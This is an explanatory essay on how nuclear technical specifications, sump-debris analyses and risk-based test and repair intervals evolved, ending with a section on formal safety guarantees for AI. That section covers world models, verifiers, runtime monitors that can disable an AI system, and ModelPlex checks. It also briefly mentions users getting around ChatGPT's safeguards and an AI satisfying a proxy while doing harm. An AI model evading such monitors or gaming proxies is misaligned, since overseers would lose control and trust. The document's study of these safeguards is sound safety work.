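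Davis-Besse met the only leakage limits its instruments could check, but it violated the ban on leakage through the boundary, probably for years. A lower limit on unidentified leaks would have helped somewhat, but other small leaks would then have caused many false alarms. A sustained rise above the plant's usual leak rate was a better clue than the rate itself. The surest check was to look at the bare metal, which the NRC ordered plants of this kind to do in 2003.

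### Debris that does not exist yet

If the lining at Davis-Besse had burst, the emergency pumps would first have drawn water from a storage tank. When the tank ran low, they would have switched to the containment sump, a pit at the bottom of the building, to recirculate the water that had poured out of the reactor. Later in 2002 the company concluded that debris could have blocked the sump.

This hazard exists at any pressurised water reactor. The jet of steam and water from a broken pipe tears insulation and paint off nearby surfaces. Water carries the fragments, along with ordinary dust, down to the sump, where strainers keep most of them out of the pumps. If enough debris collects on the strainers, too little water gets through. In simplified form, a pump keeps working as long as

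available suction head − head lost across the strainer > head the pump needs

Head is pressure expressed as a height of water. Suppose a pump needs 18 feet of head and has 24 available, and a clean strainer takes half a foot. According to the NRC's *Background Discussion and Technical Issues*, a 2012 paper for the commissioners, most plants had obtained their licences on the assumption that debris would block 50% of the strainer. Water would then pass through the other half twice as fast and lose roughly four times as much head, or 2 feet, so the pump would still have enough. But fibres can form a mat over the entire surface, and fine particles can fill the gaps between them. If the mat took 8 feet, the pump would fail. Tests later showed that this mixture can block a strainer far more effectively than the same amount of fibres or particles alone, so 50% was not a cautious estimate for a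 real accident.

The technical specifications gave little protection against this. At Palo Verde in Arizona, for example, they required staff to check the sump inlets and strainers for blockage, damage or corrosion. A strainer can pass that inspection while the insulation that would block it is still on a pipe 50 feet away.

### Why it took forty years

The NRC declared sump blockage an unresolved safety issue in January 1979. It published its findings in 1985 and advised replacing the 50% assumption with a separate assessment of each plant. But its cost-benefit analysis did not support new requirements for plants already operating, so those plants kept licences based on an assumption the agency no longer recommended. That choice is harder to excuse than the scientific delays that came later.

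The question reopened after debris plugged strainers at three boiling water reactor plants, Barsebäck 2 in Sweden and Perry and Limerick in the United States. Follow-up research showed that a pipe break could create more and finer debris than earlier work had suggested. In 1996 the NRC opened a new study of pressurised water reactors. The NRC's *Issue 191* describes preliminary calculations in 2001 for 69 representative cases, from which the staff concluded that blockage was a credible concern for these plants. In 2004 the NRC formally requested plant-by-plant evaluations.

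Most plants then installed larger strainers, and a few had already done so. Proving that the new strainers were large enough took much longer. The NRC had encouraged companies to act quickly, so many modified their plants before anyone had tested the modifications. Test results also depended on the testers' choices, such as which type of debris reached the strainer first. Some companies let debris settle in a test channel before it reached the strainer, but could not show that it would settle the same way in a real accident.

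One set of tests was supposed to show how far from a break the jet could strip insulation. NRC staff thought the results looked suspiciously favourable, and their questions led the industry to find that sections of pipe upstream of the nozzle were narrower than the nozzle, which had weakened the jet. New tests in January 2010 confirmed that the pressures had been much lower than the reports assumed, and licensees that had used the original results had to recalculate how much debris to expect.

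Researchers also kept finding new ways for debris to cause harm. Chemicals in the hot water can react with metals and insulation to form products that clog the mat. Fibres that get through the strainer can collect at the bottom of the core, where the approved limit was only 15 grams per fuel assembly. A bed of fibres there could also stop the boron in the water from mixing, so that it crystallised before operators planned to flush the core.

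In 2010, industry representatives objected to a forced solution, telling the commissioners that removing insulation from working plants would expose staff to large doses of radiation without a significant safety benefit. The objection was serious, because the doses were certain and the accident was improbable. It also benefited licensees by giving them more time for tests that might spare them the work.

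A member of the NRC's own review team raised a different objection in 2008, arguing that the staff had focused on whether plants complied with the regulations instead of whether they had solved the safety problem. A review panel disagreed, reasoning that compliance is presumed to ensure adequate safety. That presumption had been unreliable for this problem, since plants that relied on the 50% assumption had also complied.

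In 2012 the NRC offered licensees several ways to finish their analyses, including one that used calculated risk, and it closed the issue in July 2019. By then the agency was satisfied that, with the larger strainers, sump blockage was no longer a safety concern. The technical difficulties explain much of the delay after 2004, but they do less to explain why a known weakness in the analysis led to so little action at pressurised water reactors between 1985 and 2003.

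### A limit on analysed debris

The specifications changed last, and the industry had its own reason to want the change. If staff found insulation that the analysts had not counted, the sump and both trains of emergency pumps that depended on it might be inoperable. The old specifications would then require a shutdown, with no time to evaluate the discovery. In 2011 the industry suggested a separate specification for the sump. A joint industry task force proposed one, known as TSTF-567, in August 2017, and the NRC approved it in July 2018.

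Arizona Public Service's *Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-567* (2022) shows how it would work at Palo Verde. The LCO requires both of the plant's sumps to be operable. If the debris that an accident could carry to them exceeds the "analyzed limits", the crew must:

- start reducing the problem immediately
- check the reactor for leaks once every 24 hours
- make the sumps operable again within 90 days, or bring the reactor to hot standby within the next six hours and to cold shutdown within 36

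Having two sumps does not help, because debris that could block one could block both. For other faults, such as a damaged strainer, the crew has 72 hours to fix them, or less if the pumps that the fault disables have a shorter deadline. Inspections now cover the whole system, including the paths by which water drains to the sump.

The NRC's *Final Model Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* justifies the leak check on the grounds that an unexpected increase in leakage might mean a pipe is more likely to break. The check uses a water balance like the one at Davis-Besse. It can warn of a growing leak, but a crew that checks only whether the total is below the limit could miss the warning again.

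The 90 days are more debatable. The NRC justifies them by the caution built into the debris analysis and by the measures that the crew must start at once. That is reasonable if staff have found a few extra pounds of a familiar insulation, since the calculations probably have room for it. But the same 90 days apply if someone discovers an error in the analysis or an effect that nobody had evaluated. The caution built into the analysis is then a weaker justification, because the analysis itself was wrong or incomplete. Chemical reactions were once an unevaluated effect, and they mattered more than the NRC had expected.

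The limit's value is not in the specification either. At Palo Verde, the Bases refer operators to an engineering study for the analysed amounts of debris, and one permitted response to exceeding those amounts is to establish new limits by another method. The licence therefore requires the plant to stay within its analysed limits without fixing what they are. The amount of debris resembles the starting values that Criterion 2 was written to capture, but the Bases place the sump under Criterion 3, as equipment that the plant needs in an accident.

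## 1995 to 2026: using calculated risk to set test intervals and repair times

Palo Verde may run for 90 days with more debris than its analysis covers, and a standard Westinghouse plant may run for 72 hours without one train of emergency pumps. These limits are called completion times. They set how long a plant may operate after its crew learns that an assumption is false, while surveillance intervals set how long an assumption may go unchecked. Engineers originally chose most of these numbers by judgement. On 16 August 1995, the NRC issued a policy statement encouraging wider use of risk studies in regulation. Two days later, Criterion 4 brought such studies into the choice of LCOs.

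In a probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each one happens, and work out which combinations of later failures would damage the core. They add up the estimated frequencies of all those combinations to get the core damage frequency. A PRA includes cases in which several things fail together, whereas a safety analysis shows that the plant survives a chosen accident with one additional failure.

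### How often to test a standby pump

A standby pump can break without anyone noticing, because nobody is using it. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and the crew tests it every T hours. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λT, as long as that number is small. The failure is equally likely to happen at any point in the interval, so on average the pump has been broken for half the interval when the test finds it. It is therefore broken and undiscovered for about λT/2 of the time. If each test also takes the pump out of service for τ hours, testing costs another τ/T:

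unavailability ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

Testing less often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which means λ/2 = τ/T², or

T = √(2τ/λ)

With λ = 0.00001 per hour (one failure in about 11 years of standby) and τ = 2 hours, the best test interval is √400,000, or about 632 hours.

| Test interval | Broken and undiscovered | Out of service for testing | Total |
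|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.08% | 1.19% | 1.27% |
| 632 hours (26 days) | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.63% |
| 3 months | 1.10% | 0.09% | 1.19% |
| 1 year | 4.38% | 0.02% | 4.40% |

Testing this pump every week would make it slightly less available than testing it every three months. A stricter test schedule can therefore make a plant less safe, even without counting the wear from extra starts.

The formula assumes that a test finds every fault and leaves the pump in working order. The second assumption failed at Three Mile Island, if staff did forget to reopen the feedwater valves after their test. If one test in 100 leaves a valve closed and the crew finds it 48 hours later, the average downtime per test rises by 0.48 hours and the best interval rises to about 704 hours. If nobody finds the valve until the next test, the pump is unavailable for an extra 1% of the time whatever the interval, which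 is more than the total unavailability in the 632-hour row. The plant would then gain more from a better check of valve positions than from any change to its test schedule.

Two trains complicate the calculation. If the crew tests both pumps on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test, so multiplying their average unavailabilities gives too low a figure. Leaving aside the time spent testing, both are broken for (λT)²/3 of the time, or about 13 parts in a million at 632 hours. If the crew tests the second pump halfway between tests of the first, the figure drops to 5(λT)²/24, or about 8 in a million.

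Those figures are far too low if a single cause can break both pumps, such as a batch of bad lubricating oil. If only 5% of failures are of this kind, they add 0.05 × λT/2, or about 158 in a million. Analysts have few such events from which to estimate that share, but here it affects the result far more than whether the crew staggers its tests.

### How long to run with a fault

For repairs, the calculation compares the plant's risk with the equipment missing and its normal risk:

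added risk = (core damage frequency with the equipment out − normal value) × time

In an invented example, a plant has a normal core damage frequency of 0.00001 per year, and one of its two diesel generators breaks. The grid fails for a long period once in 50 years, the remaining diesel fails 2% of the time, and in 30% of those cases the crew restores power too late. That sequence contributes 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.00012 per year, which raises the total to about 0.00013, 13 times the normal value.

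If the regulator allows an added risk of one in a million for this outage, the plant may run for

0.000001 ÷ 0.00012 = 0.0083 years, or about 3 days

The larger budget, one in 100,000, allows about 30 days and equals the risk this plant normally accumulates in a year. If the plant used the whole budget three times in one year, its risk for that year would be four times the usual figure.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.177 sets out how a licensee can justify a longer completion time in this way. The 1998 version treated an added core damage probability of five in ten million as small for a single outage. The 2011 revision raised this to one in a million, or one in 100,000 if the licensee takes effective measures to reduce the risk in the meantime. The licensee does the calculation once and applies for a licence amendment that sets a new fixed time. The Westinghouse report that extended the repair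 time for an accumulator from one hour to 24 used this type of calculation.

NEI 06-09, a Nuclear Energy Institute guide that the NRC approved in 2007, lets the licensee calculate a completion time for the plant's actual condition each time something breaks. It also limits the chance of a large early release, an escape of radioactivity before people nearby could evacuate.

| Threshold in NEI 06-09 | Core damage | Large early release | Effect | Invented diesel case |
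|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action level | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | Staff must take measures to manage the risk | About 3 days |
| Completion-time budget | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | The calculated time ends | About 30 days |
| Cap | None | None | The time ends even if budget remains | 30 days |
| Rate limit | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 per year | The crew may not enter this condition by choice | Not reached |

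The rate limit is necessary because a budget alone permits short periods of very high risk. At a core damage frequency of one in 1,000 per year, a plant would take almost four days to use up the budget of one in 100,000.

The 30-day cap prevents repair times from becoming permanent exemptions for equipment that barely affects the calculated risk. If losing a pump raised core damage frequency by only one in a million per year, the risk budget would allow ten years for the repair. The plant would in effect have removed the pump from its design, even though its safety analysis still relied on the pump and the single-failure criterion still required it.

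Calculating a repair time for the plant's actual condition also helps with combinations of failures, which Eisenhut's 1980 letter tried to cover with general rules. A PRA can evaluate the specific pair of components that is out of service. If a second component breaks during the repair, the crew must recalculate within 12 hours or before the ordinary completion time runs out, whichever comes first.

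### A method in the licence instead of a number

Test intervals have moved out of the licence in a similar way. Under a surveillance frequency control programme, the technical specifications still require each test, but they replace the stated interval, such as "31 days", with a reference to a list that the licensee keeps. To change an interval, engineers follow an NRC-approved method in which they calculate the effect on core damage frequency, review the equipment's test history, and check whether the new interval would violate an assumption in the documents that support the licence. A panel of plant staff then decides whether to make the change, and the licensee monitors how the equipment performs.

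The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania first tried using calculated risk to set test intervals in 2006, and the NRC offered a standard version to other plants in 2009. South Texas Project became the first plant with calculated completion times, the time allowed for repairs, in 2007, and Vogtle in Georgia followed in 2017. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* reported that more than 80% of the operating fleet had adopted the programme for test intervals.

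That article is the industry's account of a dispute at Exelon's Byron plant in Illinois. The NRC had cited Byron for a violation over changes it made under the programme, because it believed licensees also had to put such changes through the section 50.59 test. Exelon appealed, but the NRC's regional office upheld the violation. The institute then took up the case, with a letter on 1 February 2018 and a presentation at a public meeting on 20 March. On 20 July the NRC staff accepted that their position had been wrong and withdrew the violation. Byron had made 14 changes under the programme, and plants across the country had made more than 270.

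The institute argued that a second review would add paperwork and cause needless wear from testing, with little measurable benefit. That is plausible, since the approved method already covers much of what a second review would. But the institute goes too far when it claims in its article that licensees can now set test frequencies "without being subject to NRC oversight". The licence requires the programme, and a plant that departs from the approved method can still be in violation.

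The earlier pressure trip example shows why someone might have wanted the second review. The trip setting included a 15 psi allowance for sensor drift between calibrations. If doubling the interval doubled the drift to 30 psi, the highest acceptable setting would fall from about 2,378 to 2,368 psig. The calculated core damage frequency might barely change, because other trips would also act, but the old setting would no longer protect the limit in the safety analysis. Under the approved method, engineers are supposed to look for such assumptions, and whether one review is enough depends on how well they do it.

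### What the risk model can miss

The invented diesel calculation assumed a failure probability of 2%. If the true figure were 6%, a repair would reach the permitted risk in about 10 days instead of 30, and one that took the full 30 days would incur about three times that risk. Nothing in the control room would reveal the error. Someone would have to notice it in the reliability data, which accumulate slowly for equipment that rarely runs.

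Lochbaum criticized risk studies more broadly in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade* (2000), another report for the Union of Concerned Scientists. He objected that the studies assumed plants met their safety requirements, contained no design errors and did not age, and that studies of nearly identical plants had produced quite different results. The first assumption is a particular problem here, because if a PRA takes compliance with the technical specifications as given, its results cannot straightforwardly justify relaxing them.

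The industry has since written standards for these models, and outside experts review the models before the NRC accepts them for programmes like those above. This should reduce arbitrary differences between plants, but the models will still omit failures that nobody has thought of. Engineers believed debris would cover only half of each containment sump strainer, and a model that gave the strainers a low chance of clogging for that reason would have repeated the mistake in the safety analysis. Core damage frequency also excludes fuel that is no longer in the core, so the extra heat in Millstone's storage pool would not have raised it.

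Despite these problems, judgement is not a better method. The original 72 hours for an emergency pump could also be wrong, and a fixed limit does not change when a second pump fails. With a PRA, a reviewer can at least find the 2% among the inputs and dispute it. The NRC's 1993 rule that risk calculations alone could not remove an item meeting Criteria 1 to 3 was a sensible compromise. Calculated repair times formally comply with that rule because the LCO stays in the licence, but they change how long a licensee may leave the LCO unmet.

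### Part 53 and the analysed accidents

In 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for new plants. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the publication date as 30 March, and the rules took effect on 29 April. According to the NRC, the older requirements were written mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water, and Part 53 is an alternative that also suits other designs.

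Section 53.710 defines an LCO more exactly than the older section 50.36, which refers to the lowest capability of equipment "required for safe operation". In section 53.710 (eCFR, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, 2026), an LCO is the lowest capability of safety-related equipment needed "to ensure that the design-basis accidents analyzed" meet the rule's safety criteria. The insurers who wrote to the NRC in 1982 had wanted the regulation to tie specifications to the safety analysis in this way.

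The new wording arguably gives an inspector firmer ground for objecting to a nonconservative specification, though it does not help with accidents that nobody has analysed. If an analysed accident would exceed the criteria with equipment at its stated minimum, that minimum does not fit the definition of an LCO.

Part 53 also requires a limit on how much radioactive material the reactor system may hold if an analysed accident could release too much of it. The rule replaces the separate categories of safety limits and automatic settings with "operating limits", beyond which a required safety function could fail. This suits designs without metal-clad fuel rods or high-pressure water. A molten-salt reactor, for example, can have its fuel dissolved in the coolant, so it would have no cladding to set a temperature limit for.

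Part 53 is less strict about equipment that matters for risk but is not formally safety-related. At an older plant, Criterion 4 can bring such equipment into the technical specifications. Under Part 53, the licensee is legally required to control it through its own measures, which must identify who may change the plant's configuration and ensure that every affected part of the organisation agrees. But the licence need not contain a minimum capability or a shutdown deadline for each item.

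### The July 2026 proposal

The NRC had been working on Part 53 for years when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. The order directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to base its safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The largest result so far is the reactor licensing proposal of 1 July 2026. It is 553 pages long and combines 17 measures, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

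The proposal does not list section 50.36 among its main changes, but it would change section 50.59 in two ways. First, a licensee could use a PRA to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or the likelihood of a malfunction. The licensee would do this by calculating the change's effect on core damage and large early release frequencies. The model must cover the proposed change, and the NRC must already have accepted the model for another application. The change must also preserve safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The other tests in section 50.59 would remain, and any change to a technical specification would still need an amendment.

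This changes what the test measures. Suppose a modification doubles the chance that a pump fails on demand, from 1% to 2%. An engineer looking only at the pump would call that more than a minimal increase. But if several other systems can do the same job, core damage frequency might rise by only one in 100 million per year, and the licensee could make the change without asking for approval. Supporters like this because reviewers could spend their time on changes that affect the public. But each such change slightly weakens the backup for the next, and the result depends on the model representing those other systems correctly.

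The second change concerns calculation methods. Since 1999 a licensee has generally needed approval to replace a method described in its safety analysis report, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Under the proposal, a licensee could switch methods without prior review if it runs an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, validation compares its results with experiments, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the results could be.

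The NRC argues that computers and data have improved greatly since engineers wrote the original reports, and that the cost of an amendment discourages licensees from using better tools. It cites 2023 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on how to judge whether a model is credible. Reviewers would check how a company establishes that its models are sound, instead of checking each model.

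The sump tests are a reason for caution, because the flaw in the jet tests came to light only after NRC staff questioned one set of results. A good company programme might also have caught it, but the company, unlike outside reviewers, would have been checking results that saved it money.

Another part of the proposal could affect technical specifications indirectly. It would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event", with draft guidance that sorts events largely by how often they are likely to start. The definitions would be optional for current licensees and mandatory for future applicants. The NRC expects that this could remove some events from consideration as not credible, though not those that other regulations already address, such as a complete loss of AC power. LCOs under Criteria 2 and 3 depend on the list of analysed events, so a limit that exists only because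 of one event would lose its justification if that event left the list, even with section 50.36 unchanged. An existing plant would still have to apply for an amendment to remove the limit, but a new plant might never have it.

According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the proposal would also extend licence renewals from 20 to 40 years. It would drop a requirement for renewal applications to cover technical specifications, and reduce the updates that a licensee must make to its safety analysis report after renewal. The last change deserves particular attention because an out-of-date report was part of the problem at Millstone.

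The comment period closed on 31 August 2026. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters in July that he expected the Commission to review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline lists 26 February 2027 as the publication date. Licensees must use the current section 50.59 until a final rule takes effect.

### Event reports and outside review

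On 11 September 2026, the NRC unveiled a separate proposal on event reporting (Goldberg, 2026, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). It would update the requirements for reporting nonemergency events and reduce routine reports and records (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The legal category "nonemergency" includes the calls that section 50.72 requires when a plant begins a forced shutdown or finds that it could have lost a safety function. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the NRC to eliminate reporting requirements that the institute called administrative. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final version.

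The effect of a cut would depend on which reports it removes. A telephone call lets the NRC respond the same day, but many calls concern equipment that the crew has already repaired. The written report is more useful for checking a risk model because it gives the cause, and analysts elsewhere can use it to correct the failure rates in their own models. If licensees rely more on PRA while filing fewer written reports, they will have less evidence to test its numbers.

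Supporters present the whole programme as overdue. In announcing the July proposal, the NRC (2026) quoted Nieh as saying the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The agency estimates net savings of $1.86 billion for itself and the industry, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year. Nieh also stressed that most of the new routes are optional and that the exemptions companies now seek are inefficient and unpredictable.

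Critics are more worried about who will check the work. ProPublica reported that the government had forced out career experts while the NRC rewrote thousands of pages of regulations "at a sprint", and that new nuclear companies with political connections had growing influence over policy. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) takes a middle position, accepting the aim of faster and more consistent licensing but warning that the changes must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independent oversight.

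The staffing objection seems stronger to me than the objection to risk calculations themselves. An inspector can easily enforce a fixed limit of 72 hours with a logbook and a clock. Checking a calculated limit of 30 days requires understanding the model, knowing which failures it omits, and having time to look. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes revisions to the NRC's oversight of operating reactors that cut safety inspection resources by about 38%. Better-targeted inspections might make up for some of that cut. Nieh himself has said that the reforms depend on the agency having staff with the skills to use them.

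The public will also have less time to contest some changes. Plants usually adopt the risk-based programmes by applying for an approved standard change, and these applications qualify for the shortest track under the new hearing rules. According to the National Law Review, the rules also set deadlines for decisions and abolish the hearing file that NRC staff used to provide. The NRC dropped two proposals that would have made challenges harder, one of which would have limited representation by non-lawyers.

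The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which pressed the staff in the 1990s to define "significant" in Criterion 4, would also lose some of its role. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule published on 17 November that removes the provision for referring operating licence amendments to the committee. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. The committee's chairman supported the change, and the Commission could still ask the committee to review a particular question. But the committee would no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years or have the power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days.

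## 2024 to 2026: formal guarantees for AI and the assumptions they rest on

A reactor's owner has to argue from stated assumptions that the plant would survive certain accidents, whereas developers of AI systems mostly rely on tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests cannot justify enough confidence in the most dangerous systems. It proposes that developers be required to provide a quantitative safety guarantee above some level of risk, and cites nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices as products that already have to meet very strict standards.

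Testing can find dangerous behaviour, but it can't show that none is left. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A good test result also depends on assumptions. If an automated car drives a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that later driving resembles the test. Other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and the result might then no longer apply.

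### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, according to the world model, and produces a proof or other evidence that outsiders can check.

One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model would describe how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The specification would set a limit on the risk of harmful use, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from each sequence the system accepts stays below that limit.

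The guarantee can be a proof that harm is impossible or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. They also rank world models on a similar scale. Level 1 is a trained simulator that engineers cannot inspect, level 3 is a causal model fully audited by human experts, and level 4 is a model derived soundly from the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

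People are especially hard to model. The paper suggests representing a person as a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but the designers still have to choose the set. If it is too narrow, a real pedestrian may do something outside it, but if it includes everything a pedestrian could physically do, the verifier may be unable to approve any car that moves.

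An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that an AI system could carry out elaborate plans reliably only if accurate models of the world are possible. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to be less accurate to be understandable. A third, more convincing reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

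The paper gives a simple formula for the effect of model error. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most p at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million and the system acts ten times a second, the bound falls to 96.5% after an hour (36,000 steps) and to 42% after 24 hours. The system may be far safer than that, since many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof does not establish this.

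### What the proposal says about deployment

This is one reason to limit how long a guarantee lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. The proof is also easier for a shorter period, because it has to cover fewer future steps.

They also want a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the world model still looks accurate and can disable the AI system if it doesn't. But if the AI is controlling a moving car, switching it off would be dangerous, so the design needs a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state.

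For automated cars, the monitor would watch the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. The main controller would have to satisfy a full set of driving rules, and the backup a smaller set. The backup's proof would make weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so it would still apply when the main proof no longer did. Under the paper's proposal, the car would predict trouble and act before it happens.

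As in other safety-critical industries, the developer would have to state every assumption behind its guarantee, and the regulator or the public could challenge any of them.

### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple launched a British programme to develop these ideas, with £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents, and to develop guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It also planned to demonstrate the approach in real industries and build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

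That plan has changed a great deal, and Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons. AI advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building general tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. On this second reason, ARIA's programme web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, says more bluntly that the original plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had disproved it.

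ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The programme's main application is now cybersecurity. Ammann has taken over as programme director, Dalrymple has become an adviser, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists a current round that closes on 31 October 2026, with decisions by 30 November.

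Formal verification has a better record in software than in most other fields. In an earlier US military research programme, verified components withstood expert testers' attacks on the systems that contained them, including a piloted helicopter. Writing proofs took so much labour that the method was hard to extend to large systems, and ARIA hopes AI agents can now do most of that work. Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it is extremely hard, so a small, trusted checker can accept proofs from an untrusted AI system.

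The programme has therefore moved from guaranteeing what an AI system does to guaranteeing what it produces, such as a piece of code. This needs a much smaller world model, covering perhaps a processor, its memory and what an attacker can do. But Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully.

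### Four kinds of assumption

One assumption is that the machine's hardware and software behave as the proof describes. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Another assumption is that the system in use is the one the developer verified. Ammann lists confirming this as an open problem, because a regulator that receives a company's proof needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the company's actual product.

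Other assumptions concern the inputs. A proof about a program may require that a number is positive or that a file has a certain format. A proof about a robot may require that its distance sensor is accurate to within 10 centimetres.

The surroundings must also behave as the world model describes, which is hardest to ensure when they include people, markets or other AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so they think designers should assume that conditions will change after deployment.

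Finally, the specification has to capture the harm that people want to prevent. That is easier for a robot arm that must stay inside a marked area than for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers can substitute something easier to measure, but an AI system that optimises for the substitute may satisfy it while still doing harm.

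### A car and a stationary obstacle

A standard braking example shows how much can depend on a single assumption. A car is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. Every ε seconds, its controller chooses either to accelerate at a rate of up to A or to brake at a rate of B. The problem is to find how large the gap must be for the controller to be allowed to accelerate.

In the worst case, the car accelerates as hard as it can for a full cycle before the controller can decide again. During that cycle it travels

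εv + Aε²/2

and its speed rises to v + Aε. It then brakes, and needs a further (v + Aε)²/2B to stop. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives

safe gap = v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the stopping distance from speed v. The second is the extra distance needed because the car has to wait for the next decision. If the car starts with enough room to stop, accelerates only when the gap is at least the sum of the two terms, and otherwise brakes, it provably never hits the obstacle.

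At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with B = 5 metres per second squared, A = 2 metres per second squared and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the first term is 40 metres and the second is 1.4 × 2.01, or about 2.8 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 42.8 metres.

Suppose rain cuts the available braking from 5 to 3. The safe gap becomes 66.7 + 3.35, or about 70 metres, but the controller still uses 42.8. If the car accelerates at that distance and brakes one cycle later, it hits the obstacle at 12.8 metres per second, or 46 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the brakes deliver 5.

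If a designer assumed the worst road everywhere (B = 1, roughly what a car might manage on ice), the safe gap at this speed would be 206 metres. A car that always kept that distance would be of little use in a city, so the designer has a strong reason to assume better brakes and then check that the car has them.

### Turning a proof's assumptions into checks

Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method derives such checks from the proof. It starts from a hybrid model, which combines a controller's discrete decisions with the continuous motion of a physical system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a proof about the model covers the real system only to the extent that the model describes that system adequately.

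The proved statement has the form

A → [α*]S

Here A stands for the starting conditions, not the car's acceleration. The symbol α stands for one cycle of the model, a decision and the motion that follows, and the star means the cycle can repeat any number of times. The formula means that if A is true at the start, S is true after every possible run. For the car, A is the condition that it has enough room to stop, and S is the condition that it has not hit the obstacle.

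A monitor measures the real system before and after a cycle and checks whether the model allows that change. If some run of α leads from the first measurement to the second, the proof covers the step. If none does, the system has done something that the model rules out. Checking this directly would mean exploring the model's possible runs while the car is moving. ModelPlex does the logical work in advance and reduces the check to a formula that a computer can evaluate on the measured values. It also produces a proof that the resulting check preserves safety, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*.

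Suppose the car brakes from 20 metres per second. With B = 5, its speed should fall to 19.5 after one cycle. On the wet road, it falls only to 19.7, so the monitor can detect that the braking assumption is false. Sensor error makes this harder. If each speed reading may be off by 0.15, the measured drop may be off by 0.3, so a discrepancy of 0.2 could be measurement error. After a second cycle the discrepancy is 0.4, which is too large for measurement error to explain. Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex to cover uncertain measurements like these.

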